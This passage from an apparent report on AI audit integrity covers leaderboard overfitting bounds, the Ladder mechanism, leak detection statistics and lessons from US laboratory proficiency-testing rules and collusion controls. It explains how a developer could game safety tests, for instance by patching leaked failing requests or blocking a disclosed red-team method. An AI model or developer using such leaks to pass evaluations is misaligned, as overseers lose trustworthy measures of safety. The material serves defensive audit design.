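2. A participant submits a model, and the Ladder calculates its loss on the held-out set.
3. If the loss is lower than the best so far by more than η, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η, as the new best.
4. Otherwise it publishes the old best again.

A participant receives the same reply whether their model improves slightly or gets worse. This defeats the attack that changes one answer at a time, and it leaves the majority vote with few lists known to be good.

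After k submissions, the probability that the published best differs from the true best by more than ε + η is at most

exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) ln(4k/η) + 1)

With a well-chosen η, the error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). Blum and Hardt prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √((log k)/n), even if the participant fixes all its models in advance. If the organiser publishes exact scores, the error can reach the order of √(k/n), which is far worse when k is large.

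This guarantee is also loose at realistic sizes. With 100 submissions and 4,000 items, even the best choice of η guarantees with 95% confidence only that the error is below about 20 points. The Ladder did much better in a simulated attack on 4,000 items, where its error stayed within what chance alone would produce. The simulation used a version of the Ladder that sets the step size automatically by requiring each improvement to exceed the standard error of the difference between two models.

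The Ladder assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, a follow-up, found that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Two auditors that share a bank of items and report separately to the same developer would create a similar problem.

### What coarse or delayed reporting buys

Dwork and colleagues give a limit on how much feedback can raise the probability of a misleading test result. If that probability is β when the developer has had no feedback, it is at most 2ᵏ × β after the developer receives k bits of information about the test items.

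A pass or fail verdict is one bit. A count of failures on 1,000 items has 1,001 possible values, which is about 10 bits. A list of which 20 items failed is about 138 bits, because there are roughly 2¹³⁸ ways to choose 20 items from 1,000.

Without feedback, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a 1,000-item test is wrong by more than 10 points to at most about 4 in a billion. After 20 pass or fail verdicts, which reveal at most 20 bits, the bound rises to about 0.4%. Two exact counts also use up 20 bits, and after a third the bound is above 100% and guarantees nothing. These are worst cases, and a developer that doesn't try to exploit the feedback will do much less damage. An auditor can still use the bounds to compare disclosures, and *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015) similarly proposes setting an information budget in advance and counting each answer against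 it.

Rounding scores gives limited protection. Blum and Hardt's majority-vote attack still works when the organiser rounds scores to the nearest 1.6 points on 4,000 items, because the scores of its random lists differ by about that much. Withholding small changes, as the Ladder does, is more effective.

Breaking the score down by category makes the leak worse. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, attacked four collections of language-model tests using randomly generated rules for choosing between two models' answers. In one version, the attacker saw the overall score only when a submission set a new record. In the other, it saw a submission's score on every task, provided no earlier submission had matched or beaten it on all of them. The published best score was wrong by 4.1 points in the first version and 8.4 points in the second, averaging the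 90th-percentile error across the four collections. The attacks used thousands of submissions, far more than an auditor would allow. Still, a safety audit that reports separately on biology, cyberattacks and fraud gives the developer more information it could use to game the result than one that reports a single verdict.

If an auditor withholds all results until the assessment ends, the developer gets zero bits in time to use them, so the ordinary standard error applies to that assessment. The results still count as feedback if the auditor reuses the items on the next model. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, withholds results for part of each test set. It calculates its public leaderboard from the other part and reveals the ranking based on the withheld part only after the competition ends. In the photo-quality competition that Blum and Hardt studied, the public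 part had 3,600 items and the private part had 8,400.

Real competitions suggest that ordinary reuse of a test set causes less overfitting than the theory allows. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in 1,785 submissions to the photo-quality competition, and Allouah and Duchi cite a review of over 100 Kaggle competitions that found much the same. Perhaps most participants only check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best, which is like using the Ladder voluntarily. This evidence is only moderately reassuring for audits, because a developer whose product launch depends on the result has a stronger reason to look for weaknesses in the test.

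### Detecting a leak from the scores

If some items leaked and others did not, an auditor can compare the scores on the two groups. Let the exposed group have n₁ items and a pass rate of p₁, and the unexposed group n₂ items and a pass rate of p₂. Miller's formula for the difference between two independent scores gives

SE of the difference = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

A gap of more than 1.96 standard errors would occur by chance less than 5% of the time if there were no real difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of d with groups of equal size, the auditor needs about this many items in each group:

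n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/d²

The table assumes a true pass rate of 70%.

| Share of exposed items the model has memorised | Pass rate on exposed items | Gap | Items needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 75% | 5 points | 1,250 |
| 33% | 80% | 10 points | 290 |
| 67% | 90% | 20 points | 60 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many items. FrontierMath's held-out set has only 50 problems. At a pass rate near 25%, testers could reliably detect only gaps of about 17 points or more with a set that small, however many problems were in the exposed group.

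The two groups must also be equally difficult. The auditor can best ensure this by writing all the items together and dividing them at random before anyone outside sees them. If the auditor writes the second group later, it has to use a reference model to correct for any difference in difficulty, and the uncertainty in that model's scores can double the number of items required.

Leaks are harder to detect on safety tests, where failures are rare. In the example of the 11 patched requests, the model fails on 0.9% of the old requests and 2% of new ones. A second set of 1,000 requests would show a statistically significant difference only about half the time. But the auditor can correct the result without proving that a leak happened, by discarding the old score and using the new set. The model then has only a 0.5% chance of passing.

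### Where the formulas fail

The normal approximation behind most of these figures is unreliable when a test has few items. A model with a true failure rate of 10% passes all 20 items on a test about 12% of the time, and the formula for the standard error then gives zero, as if the result were certain. Exact binomial calculations fix this, but they don't correct for leaks, and one leaked item out of 20 can move the score by 5 percentage points.

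Related test items carry less information than the same number of independent ones. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When he allowed for questions that share a passage, the standard error was about three times as large, as if the test had about a ninth as many questions. Safety tests often contain the same dangerous request in many wordings. If 100 requests each appear in 10 wordings, and the results for two wordings of one request have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 items carry about as much information as 180 independent ones. Many evaluations ignore this kind of problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical standard errors are 40 to 60% too small.

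A leak can also change the result more when test items are related. If the 20 failures in the safety example came from two requests, each worded 10 ways, the developer could pass by fixing the model's responses to those two requests. The auditor should count requests instead of wordings when calculating uncertainty and estimating how much has leaked.

The formulas hardly apply to open-ended red teaming, where testers look for any way to make the system misbehave and base each attempt on the last. There is no fixed list of items, so c has no clear meaning, and the attempts aren't a random sample. The developer would gain most from learning the testers' method. If it hears that they disguise requests as fiction, it can block that approach and defeat hundreds of prompts that nobody has written yet. An auditor that suspects such a leak could bring in a second team that doesn't know the first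 team's methods and compare how long each takes to succeed, but a handful of successes would support only a rough judgement.

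## The reporting-date rule in American clinical laboratories

Several times a year, medical laboratories in the United States receive samples whose correct results they don't know, test them, and report their answers by a set date to an organiser for grading. Since the 1990s, they have not been allowed to discuss their results with any other laboratory until the reporting date has passed.

This rule is part of the regulations under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), which Congress passed in 1988 to make tests on human specimens accurate and reliable. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal health agency, enforces the regulations. Every laboratory that tests human specimens for medical purposes needs a CLIA certificate, but laboratories that do only "waived" tests, such as simple urine pregnancy tests, don't have to take part in proficiency testing.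 As of June 2013, 35,035 of the 239,922 certified laboratories had to enrol in proficiency testing (Federal Register, 2014). In January 2020, the number was about 35,967 (Federal Register, 2022).

The 2014 Federal Register notice quotes a House committee that called proficiency testing "arguably the most important measure" of a laboratory because it examines actual results. The committee expected that some laboratories, left to themselves, would game the test by testing the samples repeatedly, giving them to better qualified staff than usual, or sending them to another laboratory. The law therefore bans these practices and imposes heavy penalties.

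### One testing event

According to CMS's October 2024 guide, *Proficiency Testing and PT Referral*, a hospital laboratory that measures potassium in blood receives samples from an approved testing programme, usually three times a year. The package contains five samples for each substance, handling instructions, and the date by which the laboratory must return its results.

Some samples need preparation that a patient's blood does not, such as adding liquid to dried material. Once the samples are ready, a technician puts them among the day's patient specimens and runs them on the usual machine. The technician records each step and enters the results. The technician and the laboratory director sign a statement that they treated the samples like patient specimens.

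All laboratories in a testing event share one reporting date. A laboratory that reports early still may not discuss its results with other laboratories until that date has passed, because others may be working on the same samples. A laboratory that misses the date scores zero, so it gains nothing by waiting until the others are free to talk.

The programme then grades the results and returns a score, an evaluation of each sample and comparisons with other laboratories. If the laboratories disagree too much about a sample, the programme leaves it ungraded and awards an artificial 100%, which CMS warns laboratories not to take as evidence of accuracy. Four correct results out of five give 80%, normally a pass, but the laboratory should still investigate the incorrect one. Copying a number wrongly also counts as an error.

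A laboratory that fails must find the cause, correct it and check whether it gave patients wrong results during the same period. If it fails two events in a row, or two out of three, it may have to stop offering the test. For a first offence of this kind, CMS can order training instead, unless patients are in immediate danger, the laboratory has a poor record or it cannot show that it has tried to fix the problem. A laboratory that has had to stop must pass two consecutive events before it can resume. Laboratories get detailed feedback only after reporting closes, so they can use it to improve their work and later scores but not to change the score they have just received.

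### What each duty prevents

The duties are in title 42, section 493.801 of the federal regulations. The table is based on the text in the eCFR, the government's online edition, as of August 2026.

| Duty | Trick it blocks | What an inspector can check |
|---|---|---|
| Test the samples with the regular workload, using the usual staff and methods | Giving them to the best analyst or the best machine | Worksheets, and patients' results from the same day |
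| Test them as many times as patients' samples | Averaging several runs, or picking the most plausible one | Machine printouts and raw data |
| In microbiology, identify organisms as precisely as for patients | Giving a vaguer answer that is harder to get wrong | Reports sent to patients' doctors |
| Do not discuss results with another laboratory or site before the reporting date has passed | Comparing answers and rerunning those that differ | Complaints, self-reports and computer access logs |
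| Do not send samples to another laboratory | Reporting a better laboratory's answers | Notice from the laboratory that received them |
| Sign the attestation | Leaving nobody responsible for special treatment | The signatures, compared with the work records |
| Keep all records for at least two years | Destroying evidence of extra runs | Whether the records are complete |

Repeated testing can greatly improve an inaccurate laboratory's chance of passing. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a result counts as correct if it is within 10% of the true value, and that the laboratory's random error has a standard deviation of 8%. A single run is then correct about 79% of the time, and the laboratory passes, by getting at least four of the five samples right, about 71% of the time. If it runs each sample four times and reports the average, the standard deviation falls to 4%, and it passes more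 than 99% of the time. Its patients still get the less accurate results, because it runs their specimens only once. The calculation assumes that the errors in separate runs are independent, so it doesn't apply to a machine that consistently reads too high, which averaging won't correct.

Comparing answers is almost as useful, because even without an answer key, a disagreement shows laboratories which samples to recheck. A laboratory that identifies 80% of organisms correctly passes about 74% of the time on five samples. Suppose it compares answers with an equally accurate laboratory whose mistakes are independent, and rechecking always resolves disagreements correctly. It can then be wrong only on the 4% of samples that both laboratories initially get wrong, so its chance of passing rises to at least 98%. The gain is likely to be smaller in practice, because rechecking sometimes fails and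 laboratories using the same equipment tend to make the same mistakes.

A technician who is willing to cheat can also sign a false statement, so the attestation does little without records to check it against. An older CMS manual for inspectors, *Regulations and Interpretive Guidelines for Laboratories and Laboratory Services*, suggests asking who ran the samples, how often, and whether the worksheets match the results sent to the programme. The manual allows the director to delegate the signature to a qualified supervisor, or to sign after the laboratory has reported, so the signature is not always a check before the results go out.

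The 2014 Federal Register notice equates two inspection cycles with roughly four years, so inspections are also about two years apart. An inspector can therefore usually see the records of every event since the last visit. Earlier records may be gone, even though a violation from the previous cycle can increase the penalty.

### Changes in the 2022 amendments

The duty to identify organisms precisely comes from amendments that CMS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published in July 2022. The agencies had found that laboratories were deciding whether to take part in a testing event based on how precise an answer the programme wanted. The amendments require each laboratory to report organisms "to the highest level" that it reports for patients. They also updated the list of tests that require proficiency testing, which now includes haemoglobin A1c, a common measure of blood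 sugar control that laboratories did not routinely use before 1992.

These changes to section 493.801 took effect on 11 July 2024 and renumbered the older rules. The ban on communication moved from paragraph (b)(3) to (b)(4), the ban on sending samples away moved from (b)(4) to (b)(5), and the rule on records moved from (b)(5) to (b)(6). Guidance written before the change uses the old numbers. The opening of paragraph (b) still requires testing to conform to "(b)(4)", which used to be the ban on sending samples away and is now the ban on communication. This seems to be an oversight, but it probably has no practical effect because both bans apply anyway.

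The American Hospital Association (2022) reports that the amended regulations also cover laboratories that volunteer for proficiency testing of waived tests. The older CMS manual told inspectors not to take action when a laboratory sent away samples for these tests, but in 2014 CMS took the position that the law covers any laboratory that takes part in proficiency testing, even voluntarily. The current CMS guide applies all the rules on sending samples away to laboratories that volunteer, so they face the penalties for breaking those rules.

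### When normal practice breaks the rule

The first duty, to treat test samples like patients' specimens, can conflict with the two bans. The conflict is worst in hospital networks, where several laboratories share staff, managers and a computer system but hold separate CLIA certificates. Staff may think of the network as one laboratory, which usually works well for patients. In 2017 the College of American Pathologists (CAP), which accredits laboratories and runs proficiency tests, published four cases in which inspectors had cited a laboratory for improper communication.

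In one case, a technician who could not identify a cell in a test sample called a supervisor at the main laboratory, as the site did for patients, and reported the supervisor's answer. The call would have helped a patient, but with a test sample it was illegal because the main laboratory had a different certificate. The reported answer also measured the supervisor's skill instead of the site's. The technician should have reported the best identification that the site's own staff could make.

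Another technician was using a test sample to check staff competence before the reporting date. The technician doubted the result but did not want to ask the supervisor, so they contacted a second laboratory. Staff there recognised the sample as part of a current test and reported the contact. CAP recommends using separate material for competence checks, so that staff can discuss it freely.

Results can leak without anyone discussing them. In the third case, several laboratories in a medical centre entered their results into a shared computer system under the identifier that CAP had given the samples. Anyone who tested later could look up the first laboratory's answers. The regulations allow a shared system, so CAP suggests giving each laboratory's samples a different, masked identifier and checking the logs to see who has opened the results.

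In the fourth case, a supervisor of bedside testing ordered samples for three affiliated laboratories. The laboratories tested the samples separately but sent their results to the main laboratory, where the supervisor entered all three sets. CAP's solution is to enter each set at the laboratory that produced it, though the same supervisor may enter all three. The supervisor still sees all three sets of results, which may be for the same samples, so the arrangement is safe only if the supervisor doesn't change any results or mention one site's results at another.

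CAP's advice refers to laboratories with different certificate numbers, but the regulation also bans discussion between separate sites of one laboratory. For sites that share a certificate, CMS recommends alternating testing events between sites, so that no two have the same samples at once. For sites with separate certificates, it suggests using different testing programmes. Either arrangement is more reliable than asking colleagues who talk every day not to discuss the samples, because it removes most of the opportunity to share answers.

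A similar conflict arises when a laboratory normally sends specimens elsewhere for further testing. For instance, a laboratory may screen blood for HIV and send every positive specimen to a second laboratory for confirmation. The regulation now requires it to treat a test sample like a patient's only up to the point where it would send the specimen away. The laboratory should then mark the result form "Would refer" or "Test not performed". The regulation bans sending test samples out for analyses that the laboratory is certified to do, but CMS tells laboratories never to send them out for any reason.

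These limits protect the comparison between laboratories but make the test less realistic. If a small site always sends patients' difficult cells to an expert at the main hospital, its score when working alone underestimates the quality of the answers its patients get. CLIA still requires each site to work alone because each certificate covers a particular laboratory, and the public may use its scores to judge that laboratory.

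### From automatic revocation to graded penalties

Until 2012, a laboratory that intentionally sent test samples to another laboratory lost its certificate for at least a year. Its owner and operator could not own or operate any laboratory for two years. CMS interpreted "intentionally" in a way that made these penalties apply even if nobody had tried to cheat.

In the 2014 Federal Register notice, CMS wrote that it had always understood intentional referral to require only an intention to act. Under this reading, a technician who deliberately mailed a sample had referred it intentionally, even if the technician was following the normal procedure for patients and did not know the rule. The older CMS manual describes intentional referral more narrowly, as sending samples away in order to use another laboratory's results as one's own. The agency's reading may therefore have been less consistent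 than it claimed, and laboratories that relied on the manual had some reason to feel misled.

Fiegl (2014) worked for CAP, which had lobbied for leniency, so his account gives the laboratories' side. He describes technicians a few months into the job who had followed standard procedures and sent samples for confirmation. After an inexperienced employee at an Ohio laboratory made this mistake in 2012, members of Congress from that state pushed for a change. The Taking Essential Steps for Testing Act (TEST Act), which became law on 4 December 2012, allowed the government to choose lighter penalties. CMS set out three levels of penalty in May 2014.

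| What happened before the reporting date passed | Penalty |
|---|---|
| The laboratory reported another laboratory's results as its own, or sent samples away for the second time in two inspection cycles | Loss of the certificate for at least a year, a ban on the owner and operator for at least a year, and possibly a fine |
| The laboratory received another laboratory's results but reported its own | Suspension or limitation of the certificate for less than a year, a fine, and a corrective plan that includes staff training |
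| The laboratory sent samples away but received no results in time | A fine and a corrective plan that includes staff training |

For a first offence, the penalty depends mainly on what information came back before the close and whether the laboratory reported it. The middle level applies even if the laboratory changed nothing, because it had the chance to check its answers against someone else's. In the notice's example of the lowest level, a courier picks up test samples along with patients' specimens, and the laboratory notices, calls the receiving laboratory and has the samples thrown away untested. Some commenters wanted no penalty for such minor cases, but CMS insisted on a fine, arguing that a system so reliant on laboratories policing themselves has to treat every violation as serious.

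This distinction does not apply to repeat referrals. The definition covers a second referral "for any reason", so a laboratory could lose its certificate for two careless mistakes within about four years. CMS argued that a laboratory has had time to train its staff after the first mistake.

A second rule, published ten days later, added a narrow exception for laboratories that send samples for the same further testing as patients' specimens. The referral is still improper and brings one of the lighter penalties, but CMS doesn't count it as intentional if it is the laboratory's first and the laboratory followed its written procedures exactly. As a result, a laboratory can face a heavier penalty for sending fewer samples. Fiegl gives CMS's example of a laboratory whose procedures require it to send every HIV-positive specimen for confirmation. If it has two positive test samples and sends only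 one, it has broken its own procedure and may lose its certificate. If it had sent both, it could have qualified for the exception. The reasoning is that a laboratory that picks out one sample is no longer following a routine and may be looking for help with a result it doubts.

The ban on owners also caused concern, because a hospital group can own dozens of laboratories. CMS kept the ban but allowed exemptions for laboratories that had no part in the violation, if patients would not be at risk. A laboratory is not eligible if it received a test sample from another laboratory and failed to report receiving it. This gives laboratories under the same owner a strong reason to report each other's mistakes, which matters because the receiving laboratory is often the only witness.

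All three levels concern samples that a laboratory sends away. Discussing results also breaks the rules, and CMS warns that it may lead to action against the laboratory's certificate, but the regulation has no similar scale of penalties for it. CAP's 2017 advice lists the penalties for a first offence as a corrective plan and a fine of $3,050 to $10,000 per day or per violation, though these amounts may have changed since.

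The government's estimates suggest that few laboratories were caught and that the penalties were expensive. The 2014 Federal Register notice counts 41 cases of intentional referral from 2007 to 2011, or about 8 a year. It estimates that 28 of them, about 6 a year, might have qualified for lighter penalties. The old penalties cost an average of $578,400 per laboratory, mostly for outside managers and directors during the two-year ban. CMS based this figure on discussions with recently punished laboratories and left out legal costs.

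In the notice, CMS assumes an average cost of $150,000 for the lighter penalties. Fiegl reports this as an estimate, but CMS had no experience of the new penalties to base it on. The total saving is about $2.6 million a year, from 6 laboratories saving $428,400 each. CMS acknowledged that the true figure could be higher or lower. For instance, a hospital that dismissed its old director could use that salary to pay the new one.

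### What the laboratory still knows

About 8 cases a year among 35,000 laboratories is roughly one laboratory in 4,000 each year. The rate could be this low because the bans work, because few laboratories wanted to cheat in the first place, or because inspectors miss most violations. The figure covers only samples sent to other laboratories, which leave shipping records and witnesses. A telephone call leaves much less evidence, so the number of cases is a poor guide to how often laboratories share answers by talking.

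The reporting-date rule is still well designed for its purpose. It states what staff may not discuss, with whom and until when, and a technician can follow it without judging whether a particular conversation would affect the score. The ban on sending samples to other laboratories blocks the other obvious way to get their answers.

Neither ban prevents special treatment inside the laboratory, because the staff know which samples are tests. They can clean and recalibrate the machine just before the run, choose a quiet hour, or look at a slide for ten minutes instead of two. The duty of equal treatment forbids all of this, but according to the 2014 Federal Register notice, no outside supervisor is present and the system depends largely on honour. An inspector who arrives months later may find an extra run in the printouts but probably can't tell whether the staff took extra care.

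R. Bruce Williams, a CAP governor whom Fiegl quotes, argues that laboratories also have their own reason not to cheat, because a failed test shows them a problem they can fix before it harms patients. This is true when failing would not have serious consequences for the laboratory. But a laboratory that failed the last event and could lose a profitable test if it fails again has a strong reason to pass first and look for the problem later.

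Even when a laboratory doesn't cheat, its score covers only part of its work. The regulation requires proficiency testing only for the main method the laboratory uses for a given test at the time. A laboratory that measures cholesterol in three ways must check two of them by other means.

Comparing these scores with results on blind samples, which look like ordinary patients' specimens, would be the most direct way to detect special treatment. CLIA's routine events don't provide that comparison, and some of their samples would be hard to disguise because staff have to follow special instructions to prepare them.

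## Collusion rules and blind samples in accredited proficiency testing

The reporting-date rule applies only to American clinical laboratories. Laboratories that test food, water, soil or paint also take part in proficiency testing, but mostly under voluntary international standards instead of a federal law with its own ban and penalties. Under these standards, the organiser of each test decides how to stop participants from sharing answers, and some organisers use methods that work even if participants talk to each other.

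### The chain of accreditation

The two main standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO/IEC 17025 sets competence requirements for testing and calibration laboratories, and ISO/IEC 17043 sets them for organisations that run proficiency tests.

An accreditation body inspects a laboratory against ISO/IEC 17025. According to *Interlaboratory comparisons other than proficiency testing* (2024) by Eurachem, a European network concerned with the quality of chemical measurements, that standard requires the laboratory to take part in proficiency testing or other comparisons between laboratories. Organisers of proficiency tests should meet ISO/IEC 17043, and many are accredited to it, according to Eurachem's *External quality assurance*. ILAC (2024), the global association of accreditation bodies, covers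 the accreditation of both laboratories and organisers, so both have outside oversight. For AI audits, Bucknall and colleagues' proposed body for accrediting evaluators would provide part of this oversight.

*Behind the scenes of EQA*, by Buchta, De la Salle and colleagues, reports that accreditation bodies and regulators use proficiency testing scores to judge whether a medical laboratory is fit to practise. It cites a study of blood tests for one type of heart attack, in which laboratories that had passed proficiency testing misclassified 0.0001% of cases and those that had failed misclassified 2%. The clinical guideline allows 1%. An honest score is therefore useful evidence of a laboratory's performance, and a laboratory that expects a bad score has a reason to cheat.

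### What organisers and participants must do

The final draft of the current edition of ISO/IEC 17043, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2023), requires an organiser to write a plan before a scheme begins. The plan must include measures to prevent collusion between participants or falsification of results, and procedures for handling suspected cases. The draft does not define collusion or prescribe a way to prevent it.

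*Collusion and Falsification in PT* (Whetton, 2023) defines collusion as an agreement to act together secretly or illegally in order to deceive. The definition covers collusion between staff within one laboratory, between separate laboratories, and between a participant and the organiser. The last is the closest equivalent to an AI auditor deliberately passing questions to a developer.

ISO/IEC 17043 also restricts when the organiser may disclose assigned values, which are the values it treats as correct. The organiser chooses the date, but must have a disclosure policy which ensures that participants "cannot gain advantage from early disclosure". It must also give participants a deadline for results and normally tell them to treat the test material like routine samples.

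The confidentiality rules mainly protect the participants. Only people involved in running the scheme may know who is taking part, unless a participant or customer waives confidentiality. Staff, contractors and committee members must keep whatever they learn from the work confidential. If someone complains to the organiser about a laboratory, the organiser must not tell the laboratory who complained unless that person agrees. Hiding the list of participants makes it slightly harder for a laboratory to find another to collude with, but laboratories that already know each other can still collude.

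Organisers apply these duties through their terms for participants. According to Whetton, participants often have to declare that they followed rules on equal treatment, communication and subcontracting much like those for American clinical laboratories. The *Participant regulations* of VSL, the Dutch national measurement institute, forbid results that falsely reflect the performance of a laboratory's individual analysts through collusion within the laboratory or with another one. If there is "clear documentary evidence", VSL may inform the accreditation body, remove the laboratory's classification and suspend its membership.

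### The Eurachem survey

Whetton surveyed organisers of proficiency tests about collusion in their own schemes. He presented their replies in a keynote at Eurachem's 2023 workshop and published the survey the next year in *Collusion or falsification of results in PT* (Whetton, 2024). In the keynote, he quoted nine short replies, ranging from "Extremely rare occurrence" to "We have concerns". One organiser thought the risk was low because participants would not fail on a single set of results. Another had introduced preventive measures.

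Whetton concluded that collusion does not appear prevalent but that organisers are well aware of it. He gave no percentage, and said that precise data are hard to obtain and that estimates differ by country and field. The survey is better evidence of what organisers believe than of what laboratories do, because organisers know only about the cases they notice.

Eurachem's *Collusion or falsification of results in PT/EQA* (2023) reports the views of a working group that discussed the problem in more detail at the same workshop. Most members were organisers. Three came from accreditation bodies, seven from government institutions and only one from a private laboratory, so the group heard little from the businesses under the most commercial pressure.

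Some members had direct experience of collusion or falsification. Participants had posted virtual samples on social media and asked for comments. A customer had asked a test kit manufacturer to take part in the same proficiency testing scheme. Two participants had submitted remarks so similar that they had probably spoken to each other. Internal discussions at one laboratory showed that staff commonly talked to other participants.

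The group blamed pressure to pass. Asked whether economic pressure made collusion more likely, members answered "YES YES YES". They said the fear of failure came from management, although an individual operator might do the cheating. They thought paying managers a bonus for passing would make things worse. They did not know whether collusion was increasing, but communication has become easier and large companies have been buying up other laboratories.

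The group wanted collusion to have much more serious consequences than failing a test. This makes sense, because a laboratory that would lose its accreditation either way risks little by cheating. But heavier penalties deter collusion only if someone can prove it, and the group thought organisers could find evidence of collusion but not prove it.

Members also disagreed about who should police collusion. Some thought it was mainly a problem for accreditation bodies and concerned the organiser only if it affected the assigned value. That view seems too narrow, since a false score misleads everyone who relies on it, even if the other scores are correct. Others accepted that the organiser needs some plan and "should not make it to easy" to collude. Whetton held participants ultimately responsible.

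Each party has only part of what it needs to deal with collusion. The organiser can compare everyone's answers but does not normally inspect laboratories. The accreditation body does inspect them, but the group thought its inspectors would struggle to find collusion without prior evidence. The organiser may be unable to pass on a suspicion without breaching confidentiality, and in a small scheme it may depend too heavily on each participant to exclude one. One member of the group wondered whether laboratories should consent in writing beforehand to having suspicions passed on. An AI auditor's contract could include a similar consent clause that names who will be told about a suspected leak.

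### Giving participants different samples

If participants receive different samples, copying becomes risky. In Whetton's example, the organiser prepares three versions of a sample that differ only in the concentration of the substance being measured. Laboratories with version A report about 0.51, those with version B about 0.66, and those with version C about 0.79. A laboratory with version A that copies from one with version B will report a result far from the correct value.

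The versions must look the same and have realistic concentrations, and the gap between them must be large enough to matter in grading. Organisers often grade a result with a z-score:

z = (x − X)/σ

Here x is the laboratory's result, X is the assigned value and σ is the standard deviation the organiser uses for assessment. A score between −2 and 2 is usually satisfactory. If honest results vary around the correct value with a standard deviation of σ, about 95% of them pass. The table shows how often a result copied from a laboratory with a different version would pass.

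| Gap between the two versions | Chance that a copied result passes |
|---|---|
| 1σ | 84% |
| 2σ | 50% |
| 3σ | 16% |
| 4σ | 2% |

With three versions of a sample distributed in equal numbers, two laboratories still have about a one in three chance of receiving the same version. For large schemes, Whetton describes a design with six versions, in which each laboratory receives three. The first gets A, B and C, the second gets B, C and D, and so on. He considers successful collusion "very, very hard" under this design.

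Giving each laboratory three of six sample versions, labelled A to F, is very effective against a laboratory that only copies a list of answers. It gives less protection against two laboratories that compare all their results, because any version they share should give them nearly the same value, and they can use the match to identify it. A laboratory with A, B and C shares at least one version with every set except D, E and F. To stop laboratories from identifying shared versions this way, the organiser would have to keep the versions' values close together, which would also make copied answers more likely to pass.

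A split-level design uses two samples with similar concentrations. Some laboratories receive the higher concentration as sample 1 and the lower as sample 2, and others receive them in the opposite order. A laboratory that copies from one with the opposite order will report its two values in reverse. An honest laboratory that mixes up its tubes will do the same, so a reversal justifies further investigation but does not prove collusion.

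Eurachem's working group thought that giving participants different versions of a sample would work only in big schemes, because each version needs enough participants for a meaningful comparison. The versions must also be equally difficult, which is easier to arrange for a chemical solution than for other material. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) describes a 2023 test by a commercial organiser, Collaborative Testing Services, in which firearms examiners had to decide whether each of four bullets came from a particular gun. None of the bullets did. One was easy to judge because it came from a completely different type of gun, but for the other three, 19% of the answers were wrongly "yes".

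A committee of the examiners' professional association found that the test sets varied considerably, even though the organiser had used the same guns for all of them. One committee member had bought two sets, and only one had marks clear enough for a definite conclusion. An examiner's score therefore depended partly on which set they received. An AI auditor that gives each developer a different version of its questions would have to check for the same problem, for example by running one reference model on all the versions.

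### Deadlines and assigned values

Whetton also suggests shortening parts of the timetable. A short reporting window gives laboratories less time to compare answers and repeat the test, but it can also hurt an honest laboratory whose machine breaks down during that window.

Some schemes can't have a short window because there is only one test object, such as a precision resistor, and passing it from laboratory to laboratory can take years. ISO/IEC warns that collusion becomes more likely in these sequential schemes, but notes that participants need feedback before the scheme ends. The organiser may therefore issue preliminary results, which let a laboratory investigate a possible error early. But a laboratory that knows its own result and how far it was from the assigned value can work out the assigned value and tell the next participant. Telling early participants only whether they passed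 would reveal less. An AI auditor that puts the same questions to several companies in turn must also decide how much to tell the early ones before the later ones are tested.

If a reference laboratory measures the assigned value beforehand, someone could leak it to participants. The organiser can prevent this by calculating the value from the participants' results after they report, but participants who collude can then shift it, especially in a small scheme, and honest laboratories may get worse scores as a result.

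Organisers can also ask for evidence that the laboratory did the work. Whetton lists method details, raw data, chromatograms (the traces that some instruments produce) and results uploaded directly from the instrument. Faking a consistent set of these is harder than copying one number.

### Finding answers that match too well

Organisers look for participants with identical results and for results that vary less than in earlier rounds. A large scheme has too many pairs of laboratories for organisers to investigate every match. Whetton's example is BAPS, a scheme with 601 laboratories in 120 countries, 12 rounds a year and more than 30 substances per round. A single substance can have 258 results, which makes 33,153 pairs of laboratories.

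Many of those pairs will agree by chance because laboratories round their results. If two independent laboratories have a 1 in 20 chance of reporting the same value for a substance, a round without any collusion would have about 1,660 matching pairs for that substance. Matches on several substances are far more suspicious. If errors are independent across substances, the expected number of pairs that match on five particular substances is only about 0.01.

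In practice, shared instruments and chemicals make the errors less independent. Whetton therefore describes a second step, where the organiser examines all the data from the round and checks whether the suspected laboratories are in the same area or belong to the same company. Written answers are easier to compare, since two laboratories working independently are unlikely to choose the same unusual wording. But colluding laboratories can change a digit or rephrase a sentence, and Eurachem's working group says that organisers have no chance of detecting collusion if it is done properly.

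### Comparing declared and blind tests

None of these methods prevents a laboratory that knows it is being tested from giving the test samples special treatment. A blind test does, if the disguise works. The terminology can be confusing because some authors call a declared test "single-blind" if the laboratory doesn't know the correct answers, and use "double-blind" for a test that the laboratory cannot distinguish from ordinary work.

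Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001), in *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing*, disguised portions of up to 72 batches of blood as patients' specimens and submitted them for lead analysis, in two phases, to up to 42 certified clinical laboratories in the United States. The same laboratories also received portions of these batches openly as test samples. A result was acceptable if it was within 4 micrograms per decilitre or 10% of the target, whichever was greater.

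The laboratories got 4.5% of the declared samples wrong and 17.7% of the disguised ones. If errors were independent and equally common in every laboratory, a laboratory allowed one error in five samples would pass about 98% of the time with declared samples and about 78% of the time with disguised ones.

In the first phase, 13 of 22 laboratories performed significantly differently on declared and disguised samples. Seven of the 22 passed on declared samples but scored below the 80% pass mark on disguised ones, and two of those seven had gross discrepancies. Parsons and colleagues concluded that about 60% of laboratories make special efforts on declared samples, but that most of the differences are clinically insignificant and unlikely to affect whether a laboratory passes overall. This is reasonable for most of the laboratories, but nearly a third passed only when they knew they were being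 tested, which is not reassuring.

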